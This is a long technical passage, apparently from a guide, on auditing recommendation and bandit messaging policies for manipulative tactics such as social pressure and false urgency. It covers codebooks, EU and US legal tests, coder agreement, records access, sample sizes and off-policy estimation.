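Exploitative messages are hardest to separate from legitimate ones when they involve social pressure. The Colombian bank's text saying that 8 out of 10 people pay their loans on time is informative if the figure is right, but it also goes to someone who currently isn't paying on time. The Michigan letter that listed the neighbours' voting records was accurate too, and it is a very clear case of social pressure, so auditors can't use accuracy as the only test.

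Grading the pressure works better than a single yes or no:

- **Level 0:** the message doesn't mention what other people do.
- **Level 1:** it states a norm, as in "8 out of 10 people pay on time".
- **Level 2:** it sets the reader's own conduct against the norm, as in "You are among the 2 in 10 who haven't paid".
- **Level 3:** it tells the reader that others will see or judge, as the Neighbors letter did.

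Only level 3 on this scale meets the definition in the table. Reasonable people would put the line at level 2, and some of the Michigan letters are hard to classify. The Hawthorne letter told recipients that only researchers would be checking, and the Self letter compared household members only with each other. The codebook needs a rule for such cases. Auditors who record the level can report the policy's selection share with the line at either level. If the policy has moved sharply towards level 3, disagreement over whether to count level 2 matters less.

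A policy that can choose the comparison group can also mislead people with true statements. Imagine a runner who trains more than most users of the app but less than most of her friends. A policy that mentions whichever group gets her to open the app may learn to compare her only with her friends. Each message would be a level 1 or 2 statement with a correct number. Coders should therefore record which group a message used and which other groups were available.

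One objection is that any persuasion could count as manipulation, including a charity's appeal to pity for strangers or a doctor's use of true but frightening statistics. Carroll and colleagues note that one published definition of manipulation is broad enough to include a harmless story that plays on emotions. An audit with a codebook that broad would only measure how persuasive the messages are.

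A codebook that counts every message as exploitative cannot detect a change. If all ten of the fitness app's templates counted as pressure, the selection share would be 100% under both random choice and the trained policy. A less obvious and more dangerous error is to count a few useful messages by mistake. If coders treat genuine deadline reminders as false urgency, and the policy learns to send more of them because people want to know about deadlines, the audit will report a drift towards exploitation that never happened. Near misses reduce this risk but don't remove it. Running the count twice, with a strict and a broad version of each definition, shows how much the finding depends on the disputed messages.

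### Legal tests

A message can meet a codebook's definition and still be lawful, and the laws that might apply have different thresholds.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It also prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. In both cases the system must have the objective *or the effect* of materially distorting behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, so a company can't avoid the prohibition just by showing that nobody planned the effect. The word "purposefully" leaves some room for argument about a learned technique, although the Commission's guidelines give the example of a system that learns manipulation because training on human feedback rewards it. The rule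 on vulnerabilities has no such word, so it better fits a policy that has learned to send threats of loss to people in financial trouble. The threshold for significant harm is high. One nagging workout reminder would almost certainly not meet it, but a series of texts that pushes an indebted person into a ruinous loan might.

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from running interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially impair their ability to decide freely. It applies only to platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, and excludes practices that the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices or its data protection law already covers. That directive covers most messages from businesses to consumers. Whether a text message or an email is part of an "interface" is also debatable.

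The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act*, published on 11 November 2026, would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Parliament and the Council have yet to negotiate the proposal. *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026) reports a timetable under which it would apply in full by 2030.

Article 10 would prohibit any trader from running an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or is otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), this extends the wording of Article 25 to traders that are not platforms and drops its exclusions. The test is the design's likely effect, so an auditor would not have to prove intent.

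A new blacklist in Part III of Annex I would prohibit ten practices in all circumstances. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) mentions fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (The Brussels Times, 2026) adds false claims that a product is almost sold out. These four practices cover false urgency and some kinds of nagging, but not emotional pressure as such. An auditor should not call a guilt or shame appeal blacklisted without citing a matching entry in the annex.

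The directive's existing blacklist, which the Commission intends to carry over, covers emotional pressure in a few narrow forms. Traders may not tell consumers that the trader's job or livelihood depends on the sale, or make materially inaccurate claims about risks to the personal security of consumers or their families. They also may not send persistent unwanted solicitations. The fitness app's message about watching friends matches none of these, so an authority would have to show that it was misleading or aggressive. Busch and colleagues cite pressuring consumers as an example of an aggressive practice.

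Article 5(3) of the current directive describes vulnerable consumers in terms of infirmity, age and credulity. The proposal replaces infirmity with disability and adds any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from a person's circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal is more critical, and points out that money worries, exhaustion or loneliness can change how someone responds to pressure. The new wording would probably cover bereavement but not tiredness at 11:40 p.m., which a contextual bandit can exploit just as easily. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a general ban on personalized advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but according to the EU Internet Law &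 Policy Blog, the relevant article of the proposal leaves it out. Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, also criticizes the proposal for being lenient on personalized advertising and unwanted emails.

Article 3(3) may matter most for apps that earn money from attention. Under it, continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision", the kind of decision that unfair-practice rules protect. A reminder that shames someone into reopening a free app could then be unfair even if the person buys nothing. Sibony and colleagues describe the provision as clarifying how the existing directive has come to be read, so an auditor need not treat the idea as entirely new. Article 17 also covers engagement streaks on the grounds that they can encourage compulsive use, but its main remedy is an off switch.

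In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Neither test requires intent. False urgency fits the deception test well, but an accurate message that shames people would have to meet the unfairness test, where the injury is harder to prove.

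None of the consumer rules fits a political campaign's letters to voters, since the campaign isn't selling anything. The AI Act could apply if the campaign used an AI system, with the same requirement of significant harm. For any of these tests, it helps if coders record beside each tactic whether the claim was true, what decision the message encouraged, and what the policy could observe about the recipient's situation.

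### Measuring agreement between coders

Two people should code the same messages separately, without knowing whether each message came from the trained policy or the random baseline. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of messages they code the same way, but this is misleading when a tactic is rare, because two coders who almost always answer "no" will agree almost all the time.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It is

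κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement to expect if each coder had given out the same number of yeses and noes at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose each coder finds guilt in 100 of 1,000 messages, and they agree on 70 of those. They also agree that 870 messages contain no guilt, so observed agreement (pₒ) is 0.94. Chance alone would give 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.67. Now suppose each coder finds shame in only 10 messages, and they agree on 4. Observed agreement rises to 0.988, but chance agreement rises to 0.9802, so kappa falls to 0.39. The coders are therefore much less consistent in identifying shame than guilt, even though their raw agreement is higher for shame.

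An auditor should therefore report kappa for each tactic. There is no natural pass mark, though many researchers look for at least 0.6 or 0.8. When kappa is low, the coders should discuss the messages they disagreed on, add near misses to the codebook and then code new messages, because agreement on messages they have already discussed proves little. For rare tactics, they will need a practice set with extra suspected cases. Kappa from that set shows whether the rules are clear, but it can't be assumed to hold for the live stream, where the tactic is rarer.

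High agreement doesn't make a definition right, because two coders who apply the same bad rule will agree perfectly. Asking recipients is a useful check, but it doesn't settle whether the definition is right either. When Shi and colleagues showed 34 people pairs of chatbot answers, one manipulative and one neutral, participants often missed flattery and other tactics that resembled ordinary politeness. A smaller group recognized some of the answers as manipulative but accepted or even preferred them.

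### Using a language model as a coder

People can code a few thousand messages, but for millions of machine-written ones an auditor will probably use a language model, as El and Zou used GPT-4o to check for misrepresentation and populism. The model should get the same codebook as the human coders, including the near misses, and the auditor should measure the model's errors against the labels those coders agreed on. The auditor should also keep the model version and instructions fixed, since a change in either could look like a change in the messages.

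A model used as an auditor should apply the rules, not report whether a message would work on it, because a tactic may affect models and people differently. When Cuvin and colleagues tested AI agents on websites with dark patterns, fake or misleading signs of popularity steered a GPT-5 agent about 89% of the time and people about 18%. To collect real examples from live websites, the team had a model flag candidates and people confirm them, which is a sensible order for an audit too.

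Confirmation is essential because most flags for a rare tactic will be false. A coder's *sensitivity* is the share of messages with the tactic that it flags. Its *specificity* is the share of messages without the tactic that it leaves alone. Take a model with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and 100,000 messages of which 0.2% use shame:

| | Uses shame | Doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 1,996 | 2,176 |
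| Not flagged | 20 | 97,804 | 97,824 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

Only 180 of the 2,176 flags, about 8%, are correct. An auditor who counted every flag as correct would report shame in 2.2% of messages, eleven times the true rate.

If the error rates are known, the auditor can correct the total without checking every flag:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

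Here the correction gives (0.02176 − 0.02) / 0.88 = 0.002, the true rate of 0.2%. But when a tactic is rare, the correction is very sensitive to small errors in specificity. If the auditor believed specificity was 97.9% instead of 98%, the same flags would give an estimate of 0.09%, less than half the true rate. Measuring specificity with a standard error of even 0.1 percentage points takes about 19,600 messages known not to use the tactic.

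It usually takes less work to have people read all 2,176 flagged messages, which is about 12 hours at 20 seconds each. This removes the false alarms but doesn't find the 20 messages the model missed. A spot check of 1,000 unflagged messages would probably contain none of them, so the auditor should test sensitivity separately on messages already known to use shame. Running the same model again can't replace human readers, because it will tend to repeat its mistakes.

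A policy that only selects templates avoids most of this. If the slots hold only names and numbers, people can code each template once and weight its label by the number of times the policy sent it. But each of the fitness app's two pressing templates could receive around half the traffic, so one wrong label would move the selection share by about 50 percentage points. At least two people should code every template, and the audit should name any they disagreed on.

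## Records, access and sample sizes

Coders can judge only the messages they receive, and the company under audit usually chooses them. Sent messages can show that a tactic exists, but to show that the policy favours it, the auditor also needs to know what else the policy could have sent. The auditor should therefore agree on a list of records with the company before any coding begins. The auditor should first ask the company to suspend routine deletion, since it may keep detailed logs for only a few weeks.

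### What to ask for

| Record | What it contains | What the audit can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward definition | The exact event that counts as a success, and how long the system waits for it | Whether the training goal gave the policy a reason to favour the tactic |
| Eligible messages | Every message the policy could have sent each time, as well as the one it sent | Whether the policy uses the tactic more than random choice would |
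| Propensities | The probability with which the policy chose each message, recorded at the time | How a different policy would have done with the same people |
| Recipient features | Everything the policy could observe about the person and the moment | Whether it singles out vulnerable people |
| Versions | Dated copies of the policy and the message pool | Whether the tactic spread through training or because staff added templates |
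| Prompts and checkpoints | Instructions to any text-writing model, and saved copies of it from different points in training | Whether the tactic came from the instructions, the original model or the training on responses |
| Holdout data | Results for a randomly chosen group whom the optimized policy doesn't serve | Whether recipients are worse off because of the policy |
| Complaints and exits | Complaints, unsubscribes, muted notifications and deleted accounts | Whether the tactic drove people away |

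The list of eligible messages is easy to overlook, but it can change a finding. Suppose the fitness app used social pressure in 60% of its messages to people who had stopped exercising, and two of its ten templates use social pressure. If all ten were available, random choice would have used it 20% of the time, so the policy tripled the rate. But the app might have a rule that temporarily withholds any template a person has seen recently. If that rule left four templates, including both that use social pressure, random choice would have used it 50% of the time, and the rule would account for most of the increase.

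A company that didn't record propensities can sometimes recompute them, but only if it kept the exact state of the policy at each send. A bandit that updates every hour goes through 720 states in a 30-day month. The company can't, however, create a holdout for a period that has passed. It can start one now, but the comparison will test the current policy, not the one that prompted the audit.

If the company deletes people from its logs when they leave, the remaining records cover only those who tolerated the messages. The auditor should therefore ask for at least the number of people who left and the last few messages each of them received.

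The auditor also has to check that the records are complete. One way is to open a few ordinary accounts without telling the company which ones they are, then check that the messages they receive appear in the log. Another is to compare the log's monthly totals with the bills from the firm that delivers the texts or emails.

### Three levels of access

| Access | What it can establish | What remains out of reach |
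|---|---|---|
| Full system: the policy, its training code and its logs | What the policy would send in situations that never arose, and whether retraining it brings the tactic back | Harm to recipients, unless there is also a holdout or an experiment |
| Logs only | How often the policy used each tactic, with whom, and how that compares with random choice | How it would treat people or situations missing from the log |
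| Outside view: messages from test accounts or volunteers | That the tactic reaches people, and some differences between accounts | The selection share across all recipients, the random baseline and the role of training |

Auditors who can run the system still need its logs, because the current policy can't show what last year's policy sent. The second row also assumes that the logs have all the relevant columns. If a log records the messages sent but not the other eligible messages the system could have chosen, it gives auditors little more than a very large outside view.

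### Legal routes to the data

An auditor hired by the company can make access to records a term of the contract. Other auditors depend on a law or on the company's voluntary cooperation, which it can withdraw. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) recounts that Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data for academic researchers in 2023 and that Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle the following year. Auditors who depend on such access may be unable to repeat their measurements after the company claims to have fixed the problem. They can reduce this risk by agreeing in writing on how long access will last, keeping copies of the data where the terms allow it, and collecting some messages independently from the start.

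The most ambitious legal route to data is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act. It covers very large platforms and search engines, defined as those used each month by at least 10% of the EU's population (about 45 million people). Van de Kerkhof (2025) explains in *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access* that regulators can demand data under Article 40(1). Article 40(4) lets researchers apply for data that isn't public, while Article 40(12) covers public data. Public data will seldom help with notifications, because only the recipient sees them.

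The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) sets out how Article 40(4) works. Its examples of data that researchers can request include individuals' histories of what they saw and how they engaged with it, the data behind personalized recommendations, and the results of A/B tests (experiments that show different versions to different users). The list is open-ended and doesn't mention notifications, but a record of which notifications each person received and opened is the same kind of data. The research must concern a "systemic risk" to the EU, which according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026) includes harm to minors and serious harm to mental well-being.

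A researcher applies to a national regulator, which has 80 working days to decide whether to send the platform a formal request for data. The request sets the dates when access begins and ends, so researchers have more security than they would with a tool the company can switch off. The platform can ask the regulator to change the request if it doesn't have the data or if sharing them would create a serious vulnerability. Commercial concerns may justify stricter conditions but not an automatic refusal. If the platform disputes the regulator's answer, it can propose mediation. The regulator may decline, but if it agrees, mediation can add up to 65 working days.

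In practice the route has been slow. Regulators began assessing the first applications on 29 October 2025, as the Belgian media regulator Medienrat (2025) announced. For an application made that day, the 80 days would have ended around the start of March 2026, although regulators can extend the limit. By mid-September, they had still not approved any applications under Article 40(4), according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), notes on a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller. Most of the platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so the Irish regulator decides most cases. The law firm Matheson had heard of one rejection there.

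Platforms must list their data in catalogues, but Weller also described these as superficial, so researchers have to guess what records exist before they can ask for them. They need a separate application for each platform. They must also belong to a research organization and have no commercial interest in the project, so a consultancy that audits for a fee can't use this route.

Enforcement over public data has moved slowly too. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because researchers could no longer access its data independently and faced obstacles when they applied for access, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Commission accepted X's compliance plan and allowed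 six months to carry it out. That puts the deadline in January 2027, about 13 months after the fine.

Very large platforms must also commission independent audits and publish the results. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) presents a searchable library of these audits and of the platforms' own risk assessments. An auditor can use it to see whether a platform has ever listed its notifications as a risk.

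In Britain, section 100 of the Online Safety Act allows the regulator Ofcom to demand any information it needs for its online safety work. In February 2026 Ofcom asked Meta, TikTok and X for figures such as how many users had been exposed to harmful content. X said answering would cost it millions of pounds. The High Court rejected the companies' challenge on 30 October, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026). Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that the court noted Ofcom wanted the information for its own purposes and might not be able to publish it lawfully. A regulator could therefore establish that a platform's messages exploit people without outside researchers being able to check that finding.

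These laws leave out most lenders, charities and fitness apps. In the EU, Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation lets people who receive messages from any company request a copy of the personal data it holds about them. Volunteers who do this can give an auditor their message histories and some of the features the company recorded. They are unlikely to get propensities or the messages that the policy could have sent but didn't. In the United States, Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act allows the Commission to order companies to report on their practices, but private auditors have no such power.

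### Protecting the recipients

Anyone who obtained the records an auditor uses to find vulnerable recipients could find those people too. A debt reminder reveals that its recipient owes money, and a column marking people who respond to threats of loss would be valuable to a fraudster. For sensitive data, the delegated regulation provides for a *secure processing environment*, where researchers analyse the data without taking them away, using individual logins that record each visit. Other auditors can ask for the same arrangement, preferably run by a third party so that the company can't watch the analysis or shut it down.

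Coders rarely need to know who received a message. The company can replace names with codes and blank out the slots in templates, but each person must keep the same code throughout so that auditors can reconstruct a series of messages that grew harsher. Blurring other details can destroy evidence. If the company rounds 11:40 p.m. to "evening", the auditor can no longer see that the policy sends streak warnings only in the last minutes of the day.

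Companies may also cite privacy when they don't want an audit. Bruns notes that platforms objected to Article 40 because researchers would supposedly mishandle sensitive data, although the same platforms regularly sell such data to customers. A request that ties each column to a conclusion, as in the table above, is harder to dismiss than a request for everything.

### How many messages to read

Sampling matters when a model writes the messages or the auditor can see only some of them. An auditor with a complete log of templates can count every send instead.

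If a share p of all messages uses a tactic, the chance that n randomly drawn messages all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the tactic at least once, the auditor needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p),

which is roughly 3/p when p is small. Take a tactic that reaches only 2% of recipients, the share of users that Williams and colleagues' models learned to single out. If it appears in every message those people get, and everyone gets equally many messages, p is 0.02 and the auditor needs 149 messages. If it appears in a tenth of their messages, p falls to 0.002 and the number rises to 1,497. An auditor who knows who the 2% are and samples only from them needs just 29.

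The formula assumes independent draws, so the 149 messages should each have gone to a different person. Reading ten messages to each of 15 people would take about as much work, but would have only a 26% chance of including anyone affected. When the tactic is occasional, reading fewer messages means opening more people's records. Reading one message to each of 1,497 people gives the same 95% chance of finding an example as reading 29 messages to each of 156 people. The second plan requires reading 4,524 messages, but it opens about a tenth as many people's records and also shows how the messages to each person developed.

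Coders also miss some instances of the tactic. If they recognize it nine times out of ten, the required sample rises from 1,497 messages to 1,663. Finding one instance shows only that the tactic exists. If it appears in 10% of the affected group's messages, estimating that rate to within 3 percentage points takes about 385 messages from that group.

An audit should therefore sample most heavily where vulnerability seems likely. For the fitness app, that might mean people with very long streaks, people who get messages late at night and people who have ignored several in a row. For a lender, it might mean people with low incomes or repeated missed payments. The guess doesn't have to be very good. Suppose the auditor flags 10% of recipients and this group contains 70% of those affected. Then 14% of the flagged people are affected, a tenth of the messages sent to those affected people use the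 tactic, and 213 messages from the flagged group are enough. When reporting an overall rate, the auditor has to weight each group by its true size, or oversampling vulnerable people will make the tactic look more common than it is.

When the auditor has no idea who is affected, dividing recipients into 50 equal groups and reading 29 messages from each takes 1,450 messages. That is hardly fewer than a plain random sample needs, even if one group happens to match the affected 2% exactly. However, the division does show which group received a suspicious message, so a second round can concentrate on that group and similar ones. The groups should be based on features the policy can observe, since it can't single people out by anything else. For a model that reads what users write, those features include the text.

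Auditors can also use the records to decide where to look, starting with people who complained or left, people who received unusually many messages, and people for whom the logged propensities are furthest from equal chance. A language model can screen the whole log and flag items for human coders. Each of these methods can miss the affected group, so part of the sample should stay fully random.

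If an auditor finds no instance of the tactic in 1,497 random messages, they can be 95% confident that it appears in less than 0.2% of messages. In an app with a million users, the system could still be shaming 1,900 of them in every message it sends them.

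## Measuring which messages the policy favours, and for whom

Once coders have labelled every template by tactic, the auditor can calculate the selection share from a complete log. The auditor then compares it with the random baseline, first for all recipients together and then by recipient group and by period.

### The overall count

Number the sends from 1 to N. For send i, let cᵢ be 1 if the message used the tactic and 0 if it didn't. Let mᵢ be the number of templates the policy could have sent to that person at that moment, and kᵢ the number of those that use the tactic. Then

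selection share = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

random baseline = (k₁/m₁ + k₂/m₂ + … + k_N/m_N) / N

Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio. At 1, the policy uses the tactic as often as random choice would.

Suppose the invented fitness app has switched to a contextual bandit that penalises recently seen messages, so two templates no longer account for almost all reminders. Every user can get any of the ten templates, and two of the ten use social pressure, so the baseline is 20%. In a month the app sends 1.5 million reminders, of which 690,000 use social pressure, so the selection share is 46%, or 2.3 times the baseline.

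Random selection over that many sends would almost always give a share within 0.1 percentage points of 20%, so luck in the individual sends can't explain the excess. But the pool has only two pressing templates, and they may have done well for some other reason, such as being short or naming a friend. Suppose they are the two most-sent templates. Ten templates form 45 pairs, so if tactics made no difference, these two would still be sent most about once in 45 times. If there were only one pressing template, it would be sent most about one time in ten. More sends wouldn't change those odds, so an auditor needs more templates or a test that changes only the wording.

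Hofer, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility*, report real selection shares from the exercise trial that Song and colleagues also analysed. There were four message types, so random selection would pick each 25% of the time. When the language model chose the type itself, it picked messages about the gains from exercise 60–70% of the time, a ratio of 2.4 to 2.8 to the random baseline. One version of the model never saw participants' ratings, so it can't have learned that preference from them. A high ratio alone therefore doesn't show that training on ratings caused the preference. The two bandits spread their choices more evenly, but each made fewer than 200 rated choices, and a bandit with so little data is still mostly exploring.

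Across all arms of that trial, messages about losses and messages comparing people with others each made up 16% of the total, well below the baseline. These figures pool the random arm with the bandits and the language models, so they don't describe any one policy.

### Who gets the pressure

An overall selection share is an average of the shares in each group, weighted by how many messages the group receives. In the fitness app, lapsed users get 40% of the sends, and 70% of their messages use social pressure. For active users it is 30%:

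0.40 × 70% + 0.60 × 30% = 46%

The average would also be 46% if the app pressed both groups equally often, or if it pressed lapsed users in every message and active users in one message out of ten. An auditor who saw only the average could not tell these policies apart.

| | Lapsed users | Active users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 30,000 | 120,000 | 150,000 |
| Messages in the month | 600,000 | 900,000 | 1,500,000 |
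| Share using social pressure | 70% | 30% | 46% |
| Ratio to the 20% baseline | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Pressing messages per person | 14 | 2.25 | 4.6 |

The last row matters because selection shares don't show how many messages users receive. This app also sends messages to lapsed users more often, so each of them gets about six times as many pressing messages as an active user. A policy that can choose to send nothing could lower its selection share for pressing messages while increasing the number people receive.

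An overall ratio of 1 doesn't rule out exploitation either. Lee and colleagues simulated five kinds of user and five messages. Each message worked best on a different kind of user, getting a response from 40% of them and 15% of the others. A test that averaged over all users found no difference between the messages, yet matching each message to the right users doubled the response rate compared with random choice. A policy that learned this matching would send each message a fifth of the time, as random choice would. If one of the five were a threat of loss, the overall count wouldn't reveal that one group was getting all of the threats.

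Activity is an obvious feature to divide recipients by, because the same message can have opposite effects on more and less active users. In *Push Notifications*, Yan describes a case in which generic tips suited new users but reduced engagement among highly active users, who engaged more when sent personalized insights.

Checking many groups produces false alarms. With 50 groups and five tactics, about 12 of the 250 comparisons would look significant at the 5% level even if the policy chose messages at random. The auditor can search for suspicious groups among half of the recipients, then test only those groups on the other half. The auditor should split the data by person, since messages to the same person tend to be alike.

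According to Lee and colleagues, when the data can't identify the best single message, a policy that varies its messages gains partly by avoiding the risk of sending everyone the wrong one, and that gain can be mistaken for personalization. This is a reason for caution if a company argues that lapsed users must prefer the messages they receive because its contextual policy gets more responses than one message sent to everyone.

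### Following the share over time

The auditor should repeat the count for each week and each version of the policy, and recalculate the baseline whenever writers add or remove templates. A rising share with a flat baseline means that either the policy's choices or its audience has changed.

Changes in the audience can also conceal growing pressure. Suppose that a few months later the fitness app uses pressure in 72% of messages to lapsed users and 32% of messages to active users, while lapsed users' share of traffic has fallen from 40% to 25%. The overall proportion of messages that use pressure has dropped from 46% to 42%, even though it has risen in both groups. Weighting the groups by their earlier shares of traffic, 40% and 60%, corrects for this and gives 48%.

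To check whether pressure builds up over a series of messages, the auditor can count by a message's place in the series instead of by date. If social pressure appears in 25% of messages sent after the person opened the previous one, and in 65% of those sent after the person ignored three in a row, the policy may be escalating. But most people who ignore three in a row are probably lapsed users, who get more pressure anyway. The auditor therefore has to compare messages within each group or, better, within each person's history.

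### Comparing like with like

Eligibility rules can change the baseline for one group but not another. Suppose five of the fitness app's neutral templates mention a current streak, so lapsed users can't receive them. That leaves five templates, two of them pressing, and raises the baseline for lapsed users from 20% to 40%. Their ratio falls from 3.5 to 1.75, not far above the 1.5 for active users.

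The policy treats the two groups differently, adding 30 percentage points to the baseline for lapsed users and 10 for active users. The ratio can hide this difference because its maximum depends on the baseline. It can't go above 2.5 with a 40% baseline, but it can reach 5 with a 20% baseline. An audit should therefore give both the ratio and the difference in percentage points. It should also give the plain 70%, because a lapsed user gets those messages whether they come from the bandit or from the eligibility rule.

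A similar difficulty led Duolingo to compare reminders only within the same type of learner. Many learners complete a lesson whatever the app sends them, especially those with very long streaks, which inflates the response rates of templates meant for those learners. In an invented example, a template for people who have wagered on their streak gets a response 60% of the time, while other templates sent to the same people get 62%. A general template gets 20%, compared with 18% for others sent to its audience. The first template has three times the response rate of the second, but only the second does better than its alternatives.

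An auditor who counts complaints or unsubscribes needs the same method. A template sent only to lapsed users will seem to drive people away, because lapsed users are more likely to leave no matter which message they receive.

An outside auditor needs the wording of message templates to code them, because a template's identifier and response rate don't reveal whether it uses guilt. According to Duolingo Research, Duolingo's public logs of 200 million reminders include the template used, whether the user converted within two hours, and "other metadata". The description doesn't mention the wording of the templates.

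The logs also come from the bandit's design stage, so they can't show which templates the finished bandit favours. Duolingo wrote in a blog post about the bandit that most readers have probably swiped away a reminder and "felt a bit guilty in the process". An auditor would have to ask the company for the template texts and post-launch logs to find out whether the bandit favours reminders that cause this guilt.

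### Estimating what another policy would have done

A company asked to drop its pressing templates will want to know what that would cost. If it recorded propensities, *inverse propensity weighting* can give an estimate without a new experiment. The method gives extra weight to messages that the old policy rarely sent, so that they also stand in for the occasions when it sent something else:

estimated result = (1/N) × Σ (qᵢ / pᵢ) × rᵢ

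Here pᵢ is the recorded propensity of the message sent, qᵢ is the probability that the other policy would have sent the same message, and rᵢ is the outcome, such as 1 for an open. If the other policy sends only gentle messages, qᵢ is 1 when the message sent was gentle and 0 when it was pressing.

Take 1,000 sends to each of the fitness app's two groups, and treat the gentle templates as one option and the pressing ones as another:

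| Group | Message | Propensity | Sends | Opens | Opens ÷ propensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Gentle | 0.7 | 700 | 70 | 100 |
| Active | Pressing | 0.3 | 300 | 24 | 80 |
| Lapsed | Gentle | 0.3 | 300 | 6 | 20 |
| Lapsed | Pressing | 0.7 | 700 | 28 | 40 |

Without weighting, gentle messages seem much better: users open 76 in 1,000 (7.6%), compared with 52 in 1,000 (5.2%) for pressing ones. Most of that gap arises because the policy sends gentle messages mainly to active users, who open more of everything. With weighting, sending only gentle messages would give an open rate of (100 + 20) / 2,000, or 6.0%, the same as sending only pressing ones. The existing mixture gets 6.4%, so dropping the pressing templates would lower the open rate by about 0.4 percentage points.

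The same calculation works for any outcome in the log, including unsubscribes, but it takes each person's situation as given. Several months of gentler messages might keep some people from lapsing, or let others lose interest, and weighting single sends can't measure either effect.

The method fails if the policy never tried an option. Suppose lapsed users had received no gentle messages. The calculation would then give 100 / 2,000, or 5.0%, as if lapsed users never opened gentle messages. A common variant, *self-normalized* weighting, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of sends. It would give 10.0%, as if lapsed users behaved like active ones. The correct answer is still 6.0%, but it can't be determined from the log. A *doubly robust* estimate, which Lee and colleagues prefer, starts from a model's prediction of each outcome and uses the weighted data to correct it.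 With no data on lapsed users who received gentle messages, the estimate for them would be only as accurate as the model's uncorrected prediction.

A policy that always sends its highest-scoring template gives that template a propensity of 1 and every other template 0. Its log can be used to estimate a new policy's results only where the new policy would have made the same choices. Very small propensities also make the estimate unreliable. At a propensity of 0.01, a single open counts as 100, so the estimate depends on a few messages that happened to be opened.

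Even a perfectly randomized log contains less information than its size suggests. If the system chose evenly at random among K messages, a policy that always picks the same message for a given person will match the logged choice in only about one send in K. With ten templates, about nine tenths of the log doesn't directly help evaluate the policy. Lee and colleagues found that a carelessly computed confidence interval can then make every candidate policy look like a significant improvement when none is. They recommend resampling the log many times, repeating the estimate on each resample, and using the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

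### Why a bandit's own averages mislead

Averages from a bandit's log can be wrong even if all recipients are identical, because the bandit decides how much data to collect based on what it has seen so far. Imagine a template that people open exactly half the time. The bandit tries it once. If nobody opens it, the bandit drops it, and if somebody does, the bandit tries it once more. Half the time the template ends with an average of 0. A quarter of the time it gets two opens and an average of 1, and a quarter of the time it gets one open in two and an average of 0.5. The expected average is

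½ × 0 + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 0.5 = 0.375,

well below the true 0.5. An unlucky start becomes permanent because the bandit stops collecting the data that would correct it, while a lucky start gets corrected by later sends.

This bias doesn't affect selection shares, which count what the policy sent, but it can mislead anyone who uses response rates from the log to argue that pressure works. If a bandit stopped sending several gentle templates early on, their recorded rates will tend to be too low, and the advantage of the templates that use pressure will look larger than it is.

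Inverse propensity weighting corrects the bias as long as every template could always be selected. Another remedy is to choose some messages at random. In *Increasing Students' Engagement to Reminder Emails Through Multi-Armed Bandits*, Yanez, Liut and colleagues (2022) studied a bandit that chose subject lines for instructors' weekly reminders. They argue for adding uniformly random choices throughout the experiment, because such a bandit may explore too little to show whether the options really differ.

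If the fitness app chose the template at random for 5% of its 50,000 daily reminders, each of the ten templates would get 250 random sends a day. It would take 100 days to reach the 25,000 sends per template needed to show a gap of 0.6 percentage points clearly. Detecting a larger gap, or comparing all the gentle templates with all the pressing ones, would take less time.

### Reading the weights

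With access to the policy itself, an auditor can also look for the rule behind the shares. This is easiest for a linear bandit with separate weights for each message, the kind Lee and colleagues used. The bandit scores each message by multiplying every feature of the recipient by that message's weight and adding up the results. Subtracting one message's score from another's shows when the bandit prefers it. Suppose the fitness app's score for a pressing template minus its score for a neutral one is

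−0.010 + 0.002 × (days since last workout).

The difference turns positive after five days. Apart from exploration, the bandit will press anyone who has been inactive for longer than that.

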